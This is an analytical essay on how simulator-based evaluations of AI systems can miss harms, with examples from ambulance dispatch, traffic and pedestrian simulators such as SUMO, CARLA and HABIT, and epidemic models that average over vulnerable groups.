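When representation fails, no choice of metric can make up for it. Let w be a complete description of a situation in the world, and let φ(w) be the simulator state that stands for it. A metric M computed from the simulator can only use φ(w), so it has the form M(w) = f(φ(w)) for some function f. It follows that

if φ(w₁) = φ(w₂), then M(w₁) = M(w₂).

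The proof takes one substitution, but the result holds for every f, including averages, worst cases and any weighting. It is also why more runs cannot reveal an omission.

A real AI dispatcher shows how this can happen. In *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025) trained a system to send out ambulances and choose where they wait between calls. In tests on emergency call data from San Francisco, it reduced the mean response time by up to 30% compared with current practice. The model describes each emergency by where it is, when it enters the system, where the patient is dropped off, and how long the service takes. An ambulance is dispatched promptly if one is free.

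Two callers might ring from the same building at the same time with the same injury. One explains the problem immediately, while the other waits several minutes for an interpreter before anyone knows where to send help. The model has no variable for the caller's language and no step between call and dispatch, so it represents both callers with the same four values, and every metric computed from it scores them alike. This omission does not cast doubt on the 30%, which concerns where to send ambulances, but nobody could use that result to show that the service is equally safe for both callers.

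The evaluator can address the problem by adding variables to the simulator or using evidence from outside it. Setia and colleagues measured how much difference extra evidence can make. In their example, an AI agent follows an instruction to email a presentation to a group that includes an outsider. The record of the agent's actions doesn't reveal the outsider, but a judge that can look up the group's members can find out.

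In two test environments, a language model that judged only the record of what the agent did and said found 53% of the confirmed harms. Setia and colleagues then added the verdicts of a second judge, which inspected the files and settings the agent had left behind, and together the two found 94%. In a third environment the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%. The second judge also raised more false alarms there, 14 in 86 harmless cases compared with 6 for the first.

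### An invented example: the ambulance dispatcher

In this invented example, a city wants to test an AI dispatcher that answers emergency calls, questions the callers and sends ambulances. Its simulator contains 10,000 calls based on last year's records. For each call it stores the time, the place, the severity and whether the caller needs an interpreter. The dispatcher passes if the mean response time, measured from the start of the call to the arrival of the ambulance, is no more than 10 minutes.

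Suppose that the mean would be 9.5 minutes if the dispatcher served everyone equally well. In fact it handles interpreters badly, and the 300 callers who need one each wait 4 minutes longer. The mean rises by

(300 × 4) / 10,000 = 0.12 minutes,

or about 7 seconds. The dispatcher scores 9.62 minutes and passes. Each of the 300 callers would have to wait almost 17 minutes longer before it failed.

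Four minutes is long compared with the delays researchers have measured. According to *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, language barriers added 15 seconds to getting the address and 44 seconds to starting resuscitation. Tate describes a trial in which using a telephone interpreter delayed resuscitation by nearly two minutes. Shorter delays would be even harder to notice in the mean but can still be dangerous. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer cite a Canadian study in which each additional minute before defibrillation reduced the chance of survival by 23%.

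In this example the city could find the problem easily because the simulator marks the callers who need an interpreter. The evaluator could calculate their mean separately and would see the full 4 minutes.

People who cannot call at all are a harder case, because a simulator built from calls leaves them out. If the 300 callers hung up before the dispatcher registered their calls, the mean for everyone else would be 9.5 minutes, and the dispatcher would score better than when it served those callers slowly. Karpova, Villa and Vallada (2025), in *Realistic strategies for dynamic ambulance relocation*, list several studies with a similar weakness, in which the simulator discards an emergency if no ambulance is free.

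It is uncertain how many people fail to call because of language. Tate reports a survey at a children's emergency department in Detroit in which nearly a third of caregivers with limited English said that being unable to communicate kept them from using the emergency number. But most such studies ask people what they would do. A study of Mexican-American stroke patients in a Texas county found no link between language and arriving by ambulance.

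The table follows five possible harms through the four conditions.

| Harm | Representation | Influence | Reach | Sensitivity | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher sends distant ambulances, and everyone waits 2 minutes longer | Yes: response time | Yes | Yes: all 10,000 calls | Yes: the mean rises to 11.5 minutes | Yes |
| Callers who need an interpreter wait 4 minutes longer | Yes: response time | Yes | Yes: 300 calls | No: the mean rises by 7 seconds | No |
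| The dispatcher sends too many patients to one hospital, where they wait for a bed | Yes: handover time | No: the simulator draws it at random | Yes | Possibly, if waiting crews delay other calls | No |
| After a train crash, the dispatcher leaves the rest of the city without ambulances | Yes: response time | Yes | No: last year had no such crash | Unknown without a test | No |
| A person who cannot use the phone never gets help | No: the simulator contains only calls | No | No | No | No |

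Each harm the simulator cannot show needs a different fix. A separate mean for calls that need an interpreter would reveal the interpreter delay. For the crowded hospital, the builders would have to make handover time depend on how many ambulances are already waiting there. The train crash needs a new scenario. The last harm needs evidence from outside the call records, such as interviews or hospital data on people who arrived late without an ambulance. Any harm the city still cannot test for belongs in the disclosure statement, the part of the evaluation report that lists untested harms.

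### Who should draw up the list

The four conditions are largely technical, but deciding which harms belong on the list is not. Douglas (2005), in *Inserting the Public into Science*, argues generally for involving the public in such decisions, and Harvard and colleagues summarize that argument and apply it to health models. Familiar democratic reasons for involving the public are that people may accept a decision more readily, officials may learn something new, and the decision may be more legitimate. Critics reply that these reasons support consulting the public about policy but don't show why anyone should consult it about a model. Douglas answers that researchers make value judgments throughout their work, so public values have to enter "into the heart of technical judgment".

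Harvard and colleagues give the example of a model, which one of them had helped to build, that was used in April 2021 to compare the risks of giving front-line workers in British Columbia the AstraZeneca vaccine immediately and making them wait. The vaccine could very rarely cause fatal blood clots. The model compared deaths but left out non-fatal side effects. It distinguished people by age, sex and front-line work, but not by race, income or household size, so someone who worked from home in an area with few infections could not learn from it whether waiting was safer. Harvard and colleagues want modellers to ask members of the public, while the model can still be changed, whether such omissions are acceptable. They also think that leaving the public out increases representational risk.

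The argument assumes that modellers have no special authority on ethical questions. That seems right even if some people reason better about ethics than others, since skill at writing simulators is no evidence of skill at ethical reasoning. *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* recommends working with experts in public health ethics and consulting communities directly.

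*Participatory Mathematical Modeling Approach for Policymaking* (Bellizzi, Letchford and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of participatory modelling that Jordan tried during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants included the health minister, a senior ministry official, World Health Organization (WHO) staff and modellers from the University of Oxford. The Royal Court's planning department later supported the work and supplied more data. Bellizzi and colleagues mention no members of the general public.

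The participants changed the model. Jordanian health experts suggested that half the population would keep their distance from others even without government restrictions, and the modellers used this figure. The policymakers helped choose the scenarios, which included closing everything except essential services on Fridays, on both days of the weekend, or all week. In the model, closing on Fridays alone reduced cases and deaths by about 90% if more than 90% of people complied carefully. Closing all week prevented only about 7% more.

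Bellizzi and colleagues write that the modelling influenced the government's policy of closing on Fridays. But the Friday closures had already begun in October 2020, and there was no comparison with what would have happened in Jordan without the model, so it is hard to say how much difference the process made.

The range of harms stayed narrow. Bellizzi and colleagues note that confining people to their homes increased domestic violence in many countries and cut vulnerable people off from essential services. But their model estimated infections, deaths and the need for hospital care, so it could not show either harm under any scenario. It also treated the country as a single region. Writing the harm list with women's organisations or people in remote areas might have revealed these gaps, though the team would still have needed data to fill them.

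### Objections to public involvement

One objection is that this work takes too much money and time. Bellizzi and colleagues needed little beyond an internet connection and standard or free software, but their participants were mostly officials and researchers already working on the pandemic. Khanom and colleagues give a better idea of what it takes to reach people outside institutions. They gave each of their 35 participants a £20 voucher, or £700 in total. They also needed interpreters, information sheets in six languages, payments for two asylum seekers who worked as co-researchers, and staff to run and analyse four sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Hazard analysis also takes time, though *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that an AI company begin with one or two people and a single type of threat, and estimates that a safety engineer can learn the method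 within a few weeks. The money and time required are significant for a small team but modest for a city that is about to automate the handling of its emergency calls.

A second worry is that the participants will not represent the public. Harvard and colleagues agree that two or three people in similar social situations are probably not enough, and propose starting with groups that modellers have persistently excluded. But representativeness matters much less for listing harms than for deciding how serious each one is, because anyone who describes a real and overlooked harm improves the list, however unusual that person is.

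Recruitment will also miss some people. Khanom and colleagues recruited through charities and community groups and looked for people with experience of emergency care, so only two of the 35 participants had never used it for themselves or someone else. Even this study may therefore provide little evidence about people who never seek help.

A powerful group can also take control of the participatory process. In Jordan, the ministry that requested the scenarios was also responsible for the policy, and some of the people who describe the project as a success are WHO staff who ran it. Their account may still be right, but a company that invited its own customers to list the harms of its product would deserve more suspicion. One safeguard is to let any participant add a harm and to require a published reason for removing one. This would prevent a company from quietly deleting a serious harm, though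 it could still pad the list with trivial ones.

The last objection is that most people know too little about simulators to help. But people can say what they fear or what has happened to them without that knowledge, and the engineers can then check the four conditions. Participants can be wrong about facts. In the British focus groups, one woman said that patients who arrive by ambulance are seen sooner, while a man had avoided the ambulance because he expected a long wait at the hospital. An evaluator should check such claims against hospital records before building them into a simulator. But even a mistaken belief about waiting times can stop someone from calling an ambulance, so it may belong on the harm list.

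People who did not take part are harder to inform. Loblay, Freebairn and Occhipinti (2023), in *Conceptualising the value of simulation modelling for public engagement with policy*, reviewed 53 texts on the subject and found little guidance on making models accessible to people beyond the core participants. A plain-language list of harms is at least easier for outsiders to read than the simulator's code, and they can point out what is missing from the list.

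## Choosing the agents and their behaviour: traffic simulators

The list of harms for a self-driving car will probably begin with the car hitting someone. It should also include crashes between other people, for example when the car brakes for no reason and a driver further back fails to stop. An evaluation can detect these harms only if the simulator includes the people involved and they behave in ways that make the harm possible.

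### Flow simulators and driving simulators

In flow simulators such as SUMO, each car has a position, a speed and a rule for choosing its next speed, but no camera. Engineers use these programs to study queues, travel times and traffic lights. Flow, a set of tools from the University of California, Berkeley, connects SUMO to reinforcement learning software so researchers can train some of the cars while the others follow ordinary rules.

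Driving simulators such as CARLA produce sensor data for one vehicle on a three-dimensional street. Users fill the street from a library of ready-made vehicles and pedestrians. According to *Actors and blueprints* in CARLA's documentation, users can change some of their attributes, such as a pedestrian's walking speed. Adding a kind of person that the library lacks takes much more work.

An evaluator needs a flow simulator to test whether a thousand AI-driven cars would jam a motorway. But it produces no images, so it can't be used to test whether a car's camera system detects a pedestrian in a dark coat.

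Flow simulators also handle encounters between different kinds of road user rather rigidly. *Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation* (Hegde, Khakpour and colleagues, 2026) explains that SUMO and similar programs combine separate models of drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, and connect them through fixed priority rules or crossing zones. This leaves out much of what people do on a busy street, such as continuously adjusting to each other and informally negotiating who goes first.

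### The Intelligent Driver Model

Simulated drivers in both families need a rule for following the car in front. One of the most widely used is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. *Beyond corridor averages* (November 2026) used it instead of SUMO's default, the Krauss model, for its physical realism.

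The driver's acceleration depends on the car's own speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv, which is positive when the gap is shrinking:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where the desired gap s* is

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

The parameter a is the car's maximum acceleration, which is how fast a driver accelerates from rest on an empty road. As the car approaches the driver's desired speed v₀, the term (v/v₀)^δ grows and the acceleration falls to zero. The exponent δ, usually 4, sets how close the car gets to v₀ before the driver eases off.

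The last term, (s*/s)², makes the driver brake when the actual gap is too small. The desired gap, s*, has three parts. The first, s₀, is the space the driver leaves in standing traffic. The second, vT, is the distance the car covers in T seconds, so the driver keeps further back at higher speeds. The third adds distance when the car is catching up with a slower one, and depends on b, the rate of braking the driver finds comfortable.

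*Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) lists typical values: a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s², v₀ = 120 km/h, T = 1.6 seconds, s₀ = 2 metres and δ = 4. With these values, a driver following another car at a steady 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has a desired gap of 34 metres (2 + 20 × 1.6) and settles at an actual gap of about 36 metres.

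Suppose instead that this driver suddenly finds a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The closing speed is now 20 metres per second, and the desired gap jumps to about 215 metres. The acceleration becomes

0.73 × [1 − 0.13 − (215/20)²] ≈ −84 m/s²,

which is more than eight times the acceleration of gravity. A real car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs at least 22 metres to stop from this speed, so it would hit the stationary car. The simulated car stops in time because nothing in the equation limits how hard it can brake.

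### Whether the model rules out collisions

Treiber and colleagues describe the model as accident-free. Albeaik and colleagues proved that if the follower starts with some gap and the leader never reverses, the gap stays above zero for as long as the equation has a solution. The result covers only one car following another in a single lane, not junctions, pedestrians or cars that scrape each other while changing lanes.

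When the starting gap is very small, as it may be after a lane change, the equation can also make the follower drive backwards, and in some cases the follower's speed falls towards minus infinity within seconds. SUMO and similar programs cut off impossible values, but Albeaik and colleagues warn that the simulation may then no longer match the model or keep its properties.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* that the model avoids collisions unless doing so would take more braking than a car can physically deliver. They add that this property makes it, or any other safe car-following model, "not suitable for evaluating driving safety".

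The driver model's settings also matter a great deal, as an experiment in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) shows. The researcher simulated two cars in one lane, made the leader brake, and recorded whether a follower driving by the IDM touched it. With the default settings, the follower kept such large gaps that it never touched the leader, so an evaluator who kept those settings would have seen no danger. When the researcher varied the settings to represent drivers from timid to aggressive, 30.2% of 4,200 braking tests ended in contact. That figure depends on the chosen mix of drivers and on how hard the leader braked, so it is not an estimate of how often real drivers crash.

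### What careful drivers hide

SUMO's builders designed its default drivers to avoid collisions. According to the *Safety* page of SUMO's documentation, these drivers should never let the gap to the car ahead fall below a minimum, 2.5 metres by default. If they do, the program registers a "collision" even if the cars have not touched, mainly to alert users to a problem with the model. It then moves the following car to the next road on its route, and the simulation continues. If a car hits a pedestrian, the program by default only issues a warning.

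These defaults make sense for studying traffic jams, where crashes would interfere with the study. They can also appeal to AI researchers. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), which studies an AI driver at junctions without traffic lights, gives the IDM's collision-free behaviour as one reason for using it to control the surrounding vehicles.

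Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a self-driving car endangers others by braking suddenly when the road is clear. In real traffic, a distracted driver might run into the back of it. If every simulated driver reacts at once and brakes as hard as necessary, this never happens, and the car gets the same collision score as one that doesn't brake needlessly.

An evaluator has at least two remedies, one of which is to make the simulated drivers worse. SUMO has settings for drivers who follow too closely, misjudge others' braking or ignore a red light. *Foretify's SUMO Behavioral Model Engine*, Foretellix's manual for a commercial testing tool, states that collision avoidance is on by default but that users can switch it off for crash tests. Somebody then has to decide how many bad drivers to include and how bad they should be.

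The other remedy is to keep the careful drivers and record how hard they brake. If a following car avoids a crash only by braking at 84 m/s², which no real car can do, the evaluator can count the event as a crash.

### HABIT: recorded people in CARLA

Pedestrians in driving simulators have mostly followed simple scripts, such as walking along a set path and crossing in a straight line. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) instead gave CARLA's pedestrians the recorded movements of real people and tested three AI driving systems among them.

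The researchers started with about 30,000 recordings of everyday human activities, mostly from motion-capture studios, with written descriptions. Their software searched the descriptions for words related to walking and movement, which left 5,108 recordings. The researchers watched these and removed those they considered irrelevant to traffic, leaving 4,730. They converted the movements to fit the skeletons of CARLA's figures and reconstructed each person's path across the ground.

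The resulting test has 110 routes and 12 kinds of weather. Each scenario contains 30 vehicles, 20 pedestrians with varied behaviour and 10 background pedestrians. The varied pedestrians first stand near the road and gesture or look around. When the car comes close, they may cross, try to cross or stay where they are. They walk around walls and parked cars, but the simulator lets moving vehicles hit them and logs the collisions.

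All three driving systems did much worse on HABIT than on the CARLA Leaderboard, the standard public test, where they had recorded zero or close to zero collisions per kilometre.

| System | Collisions per km | Risk of serious injury | Share of braking with nobody crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.24 | 10.96% | 33% |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 12.94% | 12% |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | 12.35% | Not measured |

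The injury figures are the estimated risk to a pedestrian whom the car hits. Ramesh and colleagues calculate this risk from the impact speed v, in metres per second:

P(serious injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v)).

A risk of 12.94% corresponds to an impact at about 16 km/h, while at 36 km/h the risk would be 43%. This is more informative than counting every collision equally. But speed is the formula's only input, so it gives a healthy adult, a toddler and a frail 80-year-old the same risk.

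Ramesh and colleagues treat braking when nobody crosses as a sign of overcaution. In one case InterFuser waited 12 seconds for a pedestrian who was standing still, which most people would call a fault. But if a car slows beside a child at the kerb, someone who cares most about keeping traffic moving may object, while the child's parents may want the car to slow. Counting all such braking as an error therefore involves a value judgment.

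### Different behaviour or more encounters

It would be natural to conclude that realistic pedestrians exposed weaknesses that scripted pedestrians had hidden. That is probably part of the explanation, but HABIT may also have given the cars far more chances to hit someone. The collision rate is a product:

collisions per km = crossings per km × collisions per crossing.

Suppose a system hits one in four people who step out in front of it. It would have 5 collisions per kilometre on a route where 20 people step out per kilometre, but only 0.05 on a route where one person steps out every 5 kilometres. Its collision rate differs by a factor of 100, even though it drives equally badly on both routes.

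Ramesh and colleagues ran two further tests with InterFuser. When all the pedestrians stayed idle, the system had only 0.16 collisions per kilometre, so people standing beside the road were not enough to cause many crashes. When all the pedestrians came from the left, the rate rose to 8.35. InterFuser kept wrongly predicting that they would walk from right to left, which the researchers attribute to unbalanced training data. This is good evidence that the pedestrians' direction matters, but every pedestrian in this test also tried to cross, so the number of crossings may have risen as well.

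Ramesh and colleagues did not test CARLA's scripted pedestrians in the same numbers and with the same crossing times, so the cause of the gap is unclear. If the scripted pedestrians also produced about five collisions per kilometre, the density and timing of crossings would explain most of the gap, whereas if they produced almost none, the recorded movements would explain most of it.

The timing is especially questionable. Real pedestrians often wait when they see a car coming, whereas in HABIT the car's approach can trigger the crossing. The recordings show people moving naturally, but most of them were not deciding whether to step in front of a car. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable. If somebody steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car has to brake at 9.6 m/s² from that instant to stop in time, which is more than most cars can manage. Ramesh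 and colleagues do not report how a careful human driver would have scored.

HABIT is therefore best read as a stress test. It gives strong evidence that a near-perfect Leaderboard score did not show that these systems could cope with people stepping into the road, but it does not predict that they would have 7.43 collisions per kilometre in a real city.

### People the simulator leaves out

HABIT's search for walking words removed about 83% of the recordings. Most of these were probably irrelevant to traffic, and checking 30,000 recordings by eye would have taken a great deal of work. But the search may also have excluded people who move in other ways, such as wheelchair users. A recording described as "a person rolls forward in a chair" could fail the search, even though wheelchair users also use pedestrian crossings. Ramesh and colleagues do not say whether the original collection contained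 any wheelchair users, and they report no results by age or disability.

CARLA once had a similar gap. The version that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used in *X-World* (2021) had 22 adult and six child figures but no wheelchair users. They built 28 models of wheelchairs and walking canes, attached them to existing figures, and adjusted how those figures moved. They generated 72,000 images containing 224,951 pedestrians, of whom about 8% used wheelchairs and 11% used canes.

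Zhang and colleagues used these images to measure how well vision software recognised such people and their equipment. The software generally failed to detect canes, even after ample training. Adding a group to the simulator can thus reveal a weakness that more data alone doesn't fix. But they tested recognition, not driving, so their results don't show how often a car would hit someone with a cane.

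An evaluator can use the six child figures to check whether a camera recognises a small body. But if the figures walk like short adults, the tests won't show much about the danger to real children. To simulate a child who runs after a ball, designers need a different rule of behaviour as well as a different figure.

In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund in the United States, Moura (2022) describes a researcher who tested a model on images of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal, and because it concerns one person and one model, it does not show how often such failures occur. It does justify adding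 the case to a harm list and testing it. A simulator in which wheelchairs only roll forwards would not reproduce the case.

Some harms to wheelchair users involve no collision. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2019 a delivery robot in Pittsburgh waited on the ramp between road and pavement, reportedly leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the road among moving traffic. The company paused the service. A simulator that recorded only the robot's own collisions would have missed the danger, even with a perfect model of the student.

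The way a file format classifies people can affect what a safety evaluation counts. ASAM, a standards organisation, maintains a format for describing driving scenarios. Its *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* lists "pedestrian", "animal" and "wheelchair", but ASAM now tells users to describe a wheelchair as a type of vehicle instead. There may be good technical reasons for this, but if an evaluator's program counts collisions with everything in the pedestrian category, it will leave out wheelchair users unless somebody adds them back.

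### The arithmetic of rare groups

Even when a simulator contains a group, the scenario distribution may include too few of its members to show whether they are safe. Suppose a car gets through n encounters with pedestrians without a collision. If its true collision rate per encounter is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

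p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 encounters with pedestrians without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 0.03%. If only 100 of those encounters were with wheelchair users, the bound for them is about 3%, a hundred times higher.

The difference could hide a serious danger. If the car hits one in every 50 wheelchair users it meets, it still has a 13% chance of hitting none of the 100. On average it would hit two, which would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall collision rate. An evaluator who allows one collision per 1,000 encounters would pass the car if it hit nobody else.

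Writing 10,000 encounters with wheelchair users and reporting the result separately is much more efficient than running a longer test. If wheelchair users remain 1% of all pedestrians, the evaluator needs a million encounters to bring the bound for this group down to 0.03%. The evaluator can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each group by its real share of encounters. The 10,000 encounters must differ in ways that matter, such as speed, direction and lighting, because repeating one scene provides little new information.

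Deciding how low to set the bound for a small group is a value judgment, like choosing whether to simulate scooter riders or wheelchair users.

### The case for simple agents

The most obvious advantage of simple simulated people is speed. In *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) represent a pedestrian as a moving point with a circle of half a metre around it, which follows a set path at up to 1.8 metres per second. E-scooter riders and motorcyclists are larger, faster circles. Running such a model takes very little computing power. In *Simulation for All*, Azimi and Tavakoli (2025) note that limited computing power was one reason earlier researchers reduced people's behaviour to fixed rules, and they regard many of the resulting limitations as reasonable at the time.

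Simple agents also make tests easy to repeat. A study by He and colleagues compared a car that relied on its own sensor with one that also received warnings from roadside equipment. The car hit both a pedestrian and a motorcyclist without the warnings, and neither with them. Since the pedestrian and the motorcyclist followed the same instructions both times, the warnings must explain the difference. The cause would have been harder to identify if the two had reacted to the car in complicated ways. Movements do not have to be crude to be repeatable, however. HABIT's recordings also play back the same way each time, although the surrounding traffic may still vary.

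The third advantage of careful agents is that they make it easier to attribute fault. If the other drivers always keep a safe distance and obey the rules, a collision is almost certainly the fault of the system under test. When a reckless simulated driver swerves into the car, engineers have to work out whether any driver could have avoided the crash. Careful agents are therefore useful for finding faults in the driving software, but they should not be the only agents used to judge safety, because people on real roads make mistakes. A child who runs into the road may have broken a rule, but the car should still stop if it can.

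Some models fall between a moving point and a recorded person. In Hegde and colleagues' simulator, a pedestrian accumulates evidence that it is safe to cross and sets off when the total passes a threshold, with some random variation. The pedestrian therefore responds to traffic, and researchers can raise or lower the threshold to represent cautious or impatient people. Other researchers have begun to generate pedestrians' movements with language models. An evaluator can use simple agents to compare versions of a system and more varied ones to look for failures, provided that the report does not present the results of the comparison as evidence about failures.

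### What credibility rules ask about road users

Some test protocols specify the road users. The scenarios that He and colleagues adapted come from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars for consumers. They include an adult pedestrian crossing from the near side, an adult cyclist ahead of the car, and a motorcyclist whose path the car crosses as it turns. Everyone who follows the protocol tests against the same road users, which makes results comparable, but none of their tests cover road users or behaviours that the protocol leaves out.

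The UN regulations of June 2026 and the international standard published that November set rules for the credibility of simulators. They cover the tool and its use but do not list which road users to simulate, which probably leaves much of that choice to the manufacturer.

Even if a simulator's adults moved exactly like real ones, it would not show that the car is safe around children or wheelchair users. A regulator can address this by asking the manufacturer to list the groups of people the car will meet where it drives, and to report how many encounters with each group the test included.

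## Choosing which groups to distinguish: epidemic simulators

An epidemic simulator can include everyone in a country and still hide differences between groups by treating everyone alike, whereas a traffic simulator usually leaves a group out by including none of its members. Hiding these differences matters in tests of AI systems that recommend restrictions, because restrictions rarely affect everyone in the same way.

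### How a compartment model works

The simplest epidemic simulators are *compartment models*, which sort people by their state of infection and track only how many are in each state. In the common SEIR version, people start out susceptible (S). When they catch the disease they become exposed (E), which means that they cannot yet pass it on. They then become infectious (I) and finally recover (R). In a population of N people, the numbers change each day as follows:

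dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI.

The parameter β is the number of people someone meets per day multiplied by the chance that a meeting with an infectious person passes on the disease. On average, people spend 1/σ days in the exposed state and 1/γ days in the infectious state. If β is 0.3 and people stay infectious for 10 days, each early case infects about three others. Epidemiologists call this number R₀.

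Using the fraction I/N means assuming that everyone mixes alike, so the chance that any person you meet is infectious equals the share of infectious people in the whole population. If that share is 1%, every susceptible person has a daily risk of infection of 0.3 × 1% = 0.3%, whether they live alone or share a dining room with 40 other care-home residents.

A model without groups can suggest that an epidemic is under control when it isn't. Suppose that 990,000 people live under a lockdown in which each case infects 0.8 others, and 10,000 people live in care homes where each case infects 1.8 others, nearly all in the same home. The average is 0.81, so the model would show the epidemic shrinking while it grew inside the care homes. Something similar may have happened in the UK in spring 2020. Ian Hall (2025), a mathematical epidemiologist who co-chaired the government's scientific working group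 on social care, quotes the working group's finding that numbers in care homes kept rising more than cases in the community after the lockdown began.

Modellers can split each compartment into groups, but they then have to estimate how often people in each group meet people in every other group. They can instead simulate each person separately.

### A simulated town of 1,000 people

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced PandemicSimulator, an agent-based simulator. It typically contains 1,000 people, each with an age, a daily routine and either normal or high medical risk. Children go to school, working adults go to work, and adults visit grocery shops, other shops and a favourite hair salon. The simulator has 300 homes and one hospital that can hold ten patients.

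Each hour, the simulator draws at random who meets whom at each location. A susceptible person's chance of catching the disease that day is

1 − ∏(1 − aₖ),

where the product covers every meeting with an infectious person k, and aₖ is that person's chance of passing on the disease in one meeting. The average is 3%, so somebody with ten such meetings in a day has about a 26% chance of infection. The disease then follows a more detailed version of the SEIR stages. Among people aged 65 or over who develop symptoms, about 5% of those at normal risk need hospital care, compared with 49% of those at high risk.

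This improves on even mixing. The simulator represents who goes to school and whom they live with, so researchers can use it to study what happens when schools close.

PandemicSimulator has no care homes. Its retired people live either with other retired people or in a household with at least one working adult, so nobody lives among dozens of frail residents and visiting carers. In April 2020, Hall and government modellers estimated that in an enclosed community of about 50 people with 20 staff, around 80% could catch the virus, mostly within a month. The simulator cannot produce such an outbreak. It also does not represent race, income or disability. Users can add new kinds of location, but they would have to supply the contact rates.

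The AI plays the government, and each day it can move up or down one stage on a five-stage scale of restrictions or stay where it is. Stage 4 closes schools, hair salons, offices and non-food shops, cuts contacts elsewhere by 70% and bans gatherings. Schools and hair salons always close together, so the AI cannot keep schools open by closing salons.

Apart from a small penalty for changing stage, the daily reward is

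r = −0.4 · max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 · (stage/4)^1.5,

where n is the number of people in critical condition and C is the hospital's capacity. With ten or fewer critical patients the first term is zero. An eleventh costs 0.04, slightly more than a day at stage 2, which costs 0.035. Deaths do not appear in the formula, so a patient who dies while the hospital has room costs nothing. Lost schooling and lost wages count only through the stage number, whoever bears them. (Other researchers later used this simulator to study an AI that ignored political cost.)

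Over 30 runs with different random starting conditions, the trained AI outperformed the best hand-written rule on every measure that Kompella and colleagues plotted. They tracked deaths and critical cases only as totals for the town. An evaluator could learn more from the same runs by counting deaths separately for each age and risk level, since the simulator already stores both.

Kompella and colleagues adjusted the spread rate until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. This checks the timing of the epidemic, but a simulator could match the timing and still be wrong about who dies. They call the contact rates for each location a "best guess". They present the work as a proof of concept and write that anyone using it for real policy would first have to calibrate it with local data and experts.

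Some newer simulators divide people no more finely. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a community of 1,000 people, in three age groups, to compare AI methods on infections, hospital cases and the economy. Everyone over 30 has a job, apparently including people in their nineties. The simulator's designers wanted a minimal model to demonstrate their metrics, and the simplification may be harmless for that purpose, but it would matter a great deal in a test of whether the AI's policies are safe for old people.

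*EpiWorld* (2026) tests language models as policymakers and compares them with older AI methods. Other researchers had designed those methods for different simulators, one of which divided the population by age. *EpiWorld* replaces these simulators with its own. This makes the comparison fairer, but any group missing from the shared simulator is also missing from the results for every method.

### How an average can hide a loss

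Suppose that 900,000 people each face a 0.1% risk of dying in an epidemic, and 100,000 people each face a 2% risk. The expected number of deaths is

900,000 × 0.001 + 100,000 × 0.02 = 900 + 2,000 = 2,900.

An AI proposes a policy that halves the first group's risk and raises the second group's by a tenth. The expected number becomes

900,000 × 0.0005 + 100,000 × 0.022 = 450 + 2,200 = 2,650.

The policy prevents 250 deaths overall, but 200 more people die in the smaller group. Members of that group go from 20 times to 44 times as likely to die as everyone else. Their risk could rise by up to 22.5% without increasing total deaths.

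A simulator that treats the million people alike would show the average risk falling from 0.29% to 0.265%. An evaluator who saw only those figures would approve the policy without knowing that it harmed some people.

The policy may still be right. Some people would accept it because 250 fewer people die, while others would object to making those already in most danger worse off. With separate figures, they could at least debate this trade-off, or look for a version that also protects the smaller group.

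If a policy changes every group's risk in the same proportion, the average risk moves in the same direction as each group's. Separate groups are therefore most useful where an action could help some people and harm others. Closing offices might do this if it protects people who can work from home but sends others back to crowded households.

### Questions a vaccination model could not answer

Harvard and colleagues studied a British Columbia model of the AstraZeneca vaccine. The model distinguishes people by age, sex and front-line work, so it has more groups than a simple compartment model.

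The modellers ran the model with two estimates of the risk of blood clots from the vaccine, so readers could see how much the difference mattered. The European Medicines Agency put the risk at 1 in 153,000, with a 21% chance of death, while Canada's advisory committee on immunization put it at 1 in 100,000, with a 40% chance of death. That is one death for about every 730,000 people vaccinated on the European estimate, and one for every 250,000 on the Canadian. The modellers also tried values of 1.15, 1.35 and 1.5 for the number of people each case infects.

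Several reasonable questions still had no answer:

- Would fewer people die if the province offered the vaccine first to people in crowded households, or in certain postal codes, income brackets or racial groups?
- Should a 45-year-old who works from home and meets few people take this vaccine now or wait for another?
- What if clots were as common as 1 in 50,000?
- How do non-fatal side effects, such as unusually heavy menstrual bleeding, compare with the benefits?

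The second question had practical importance in northern British Columbia, where each case infected an average of only 0.93 to 1.02 others in April 2021, below the lowest value in the model.

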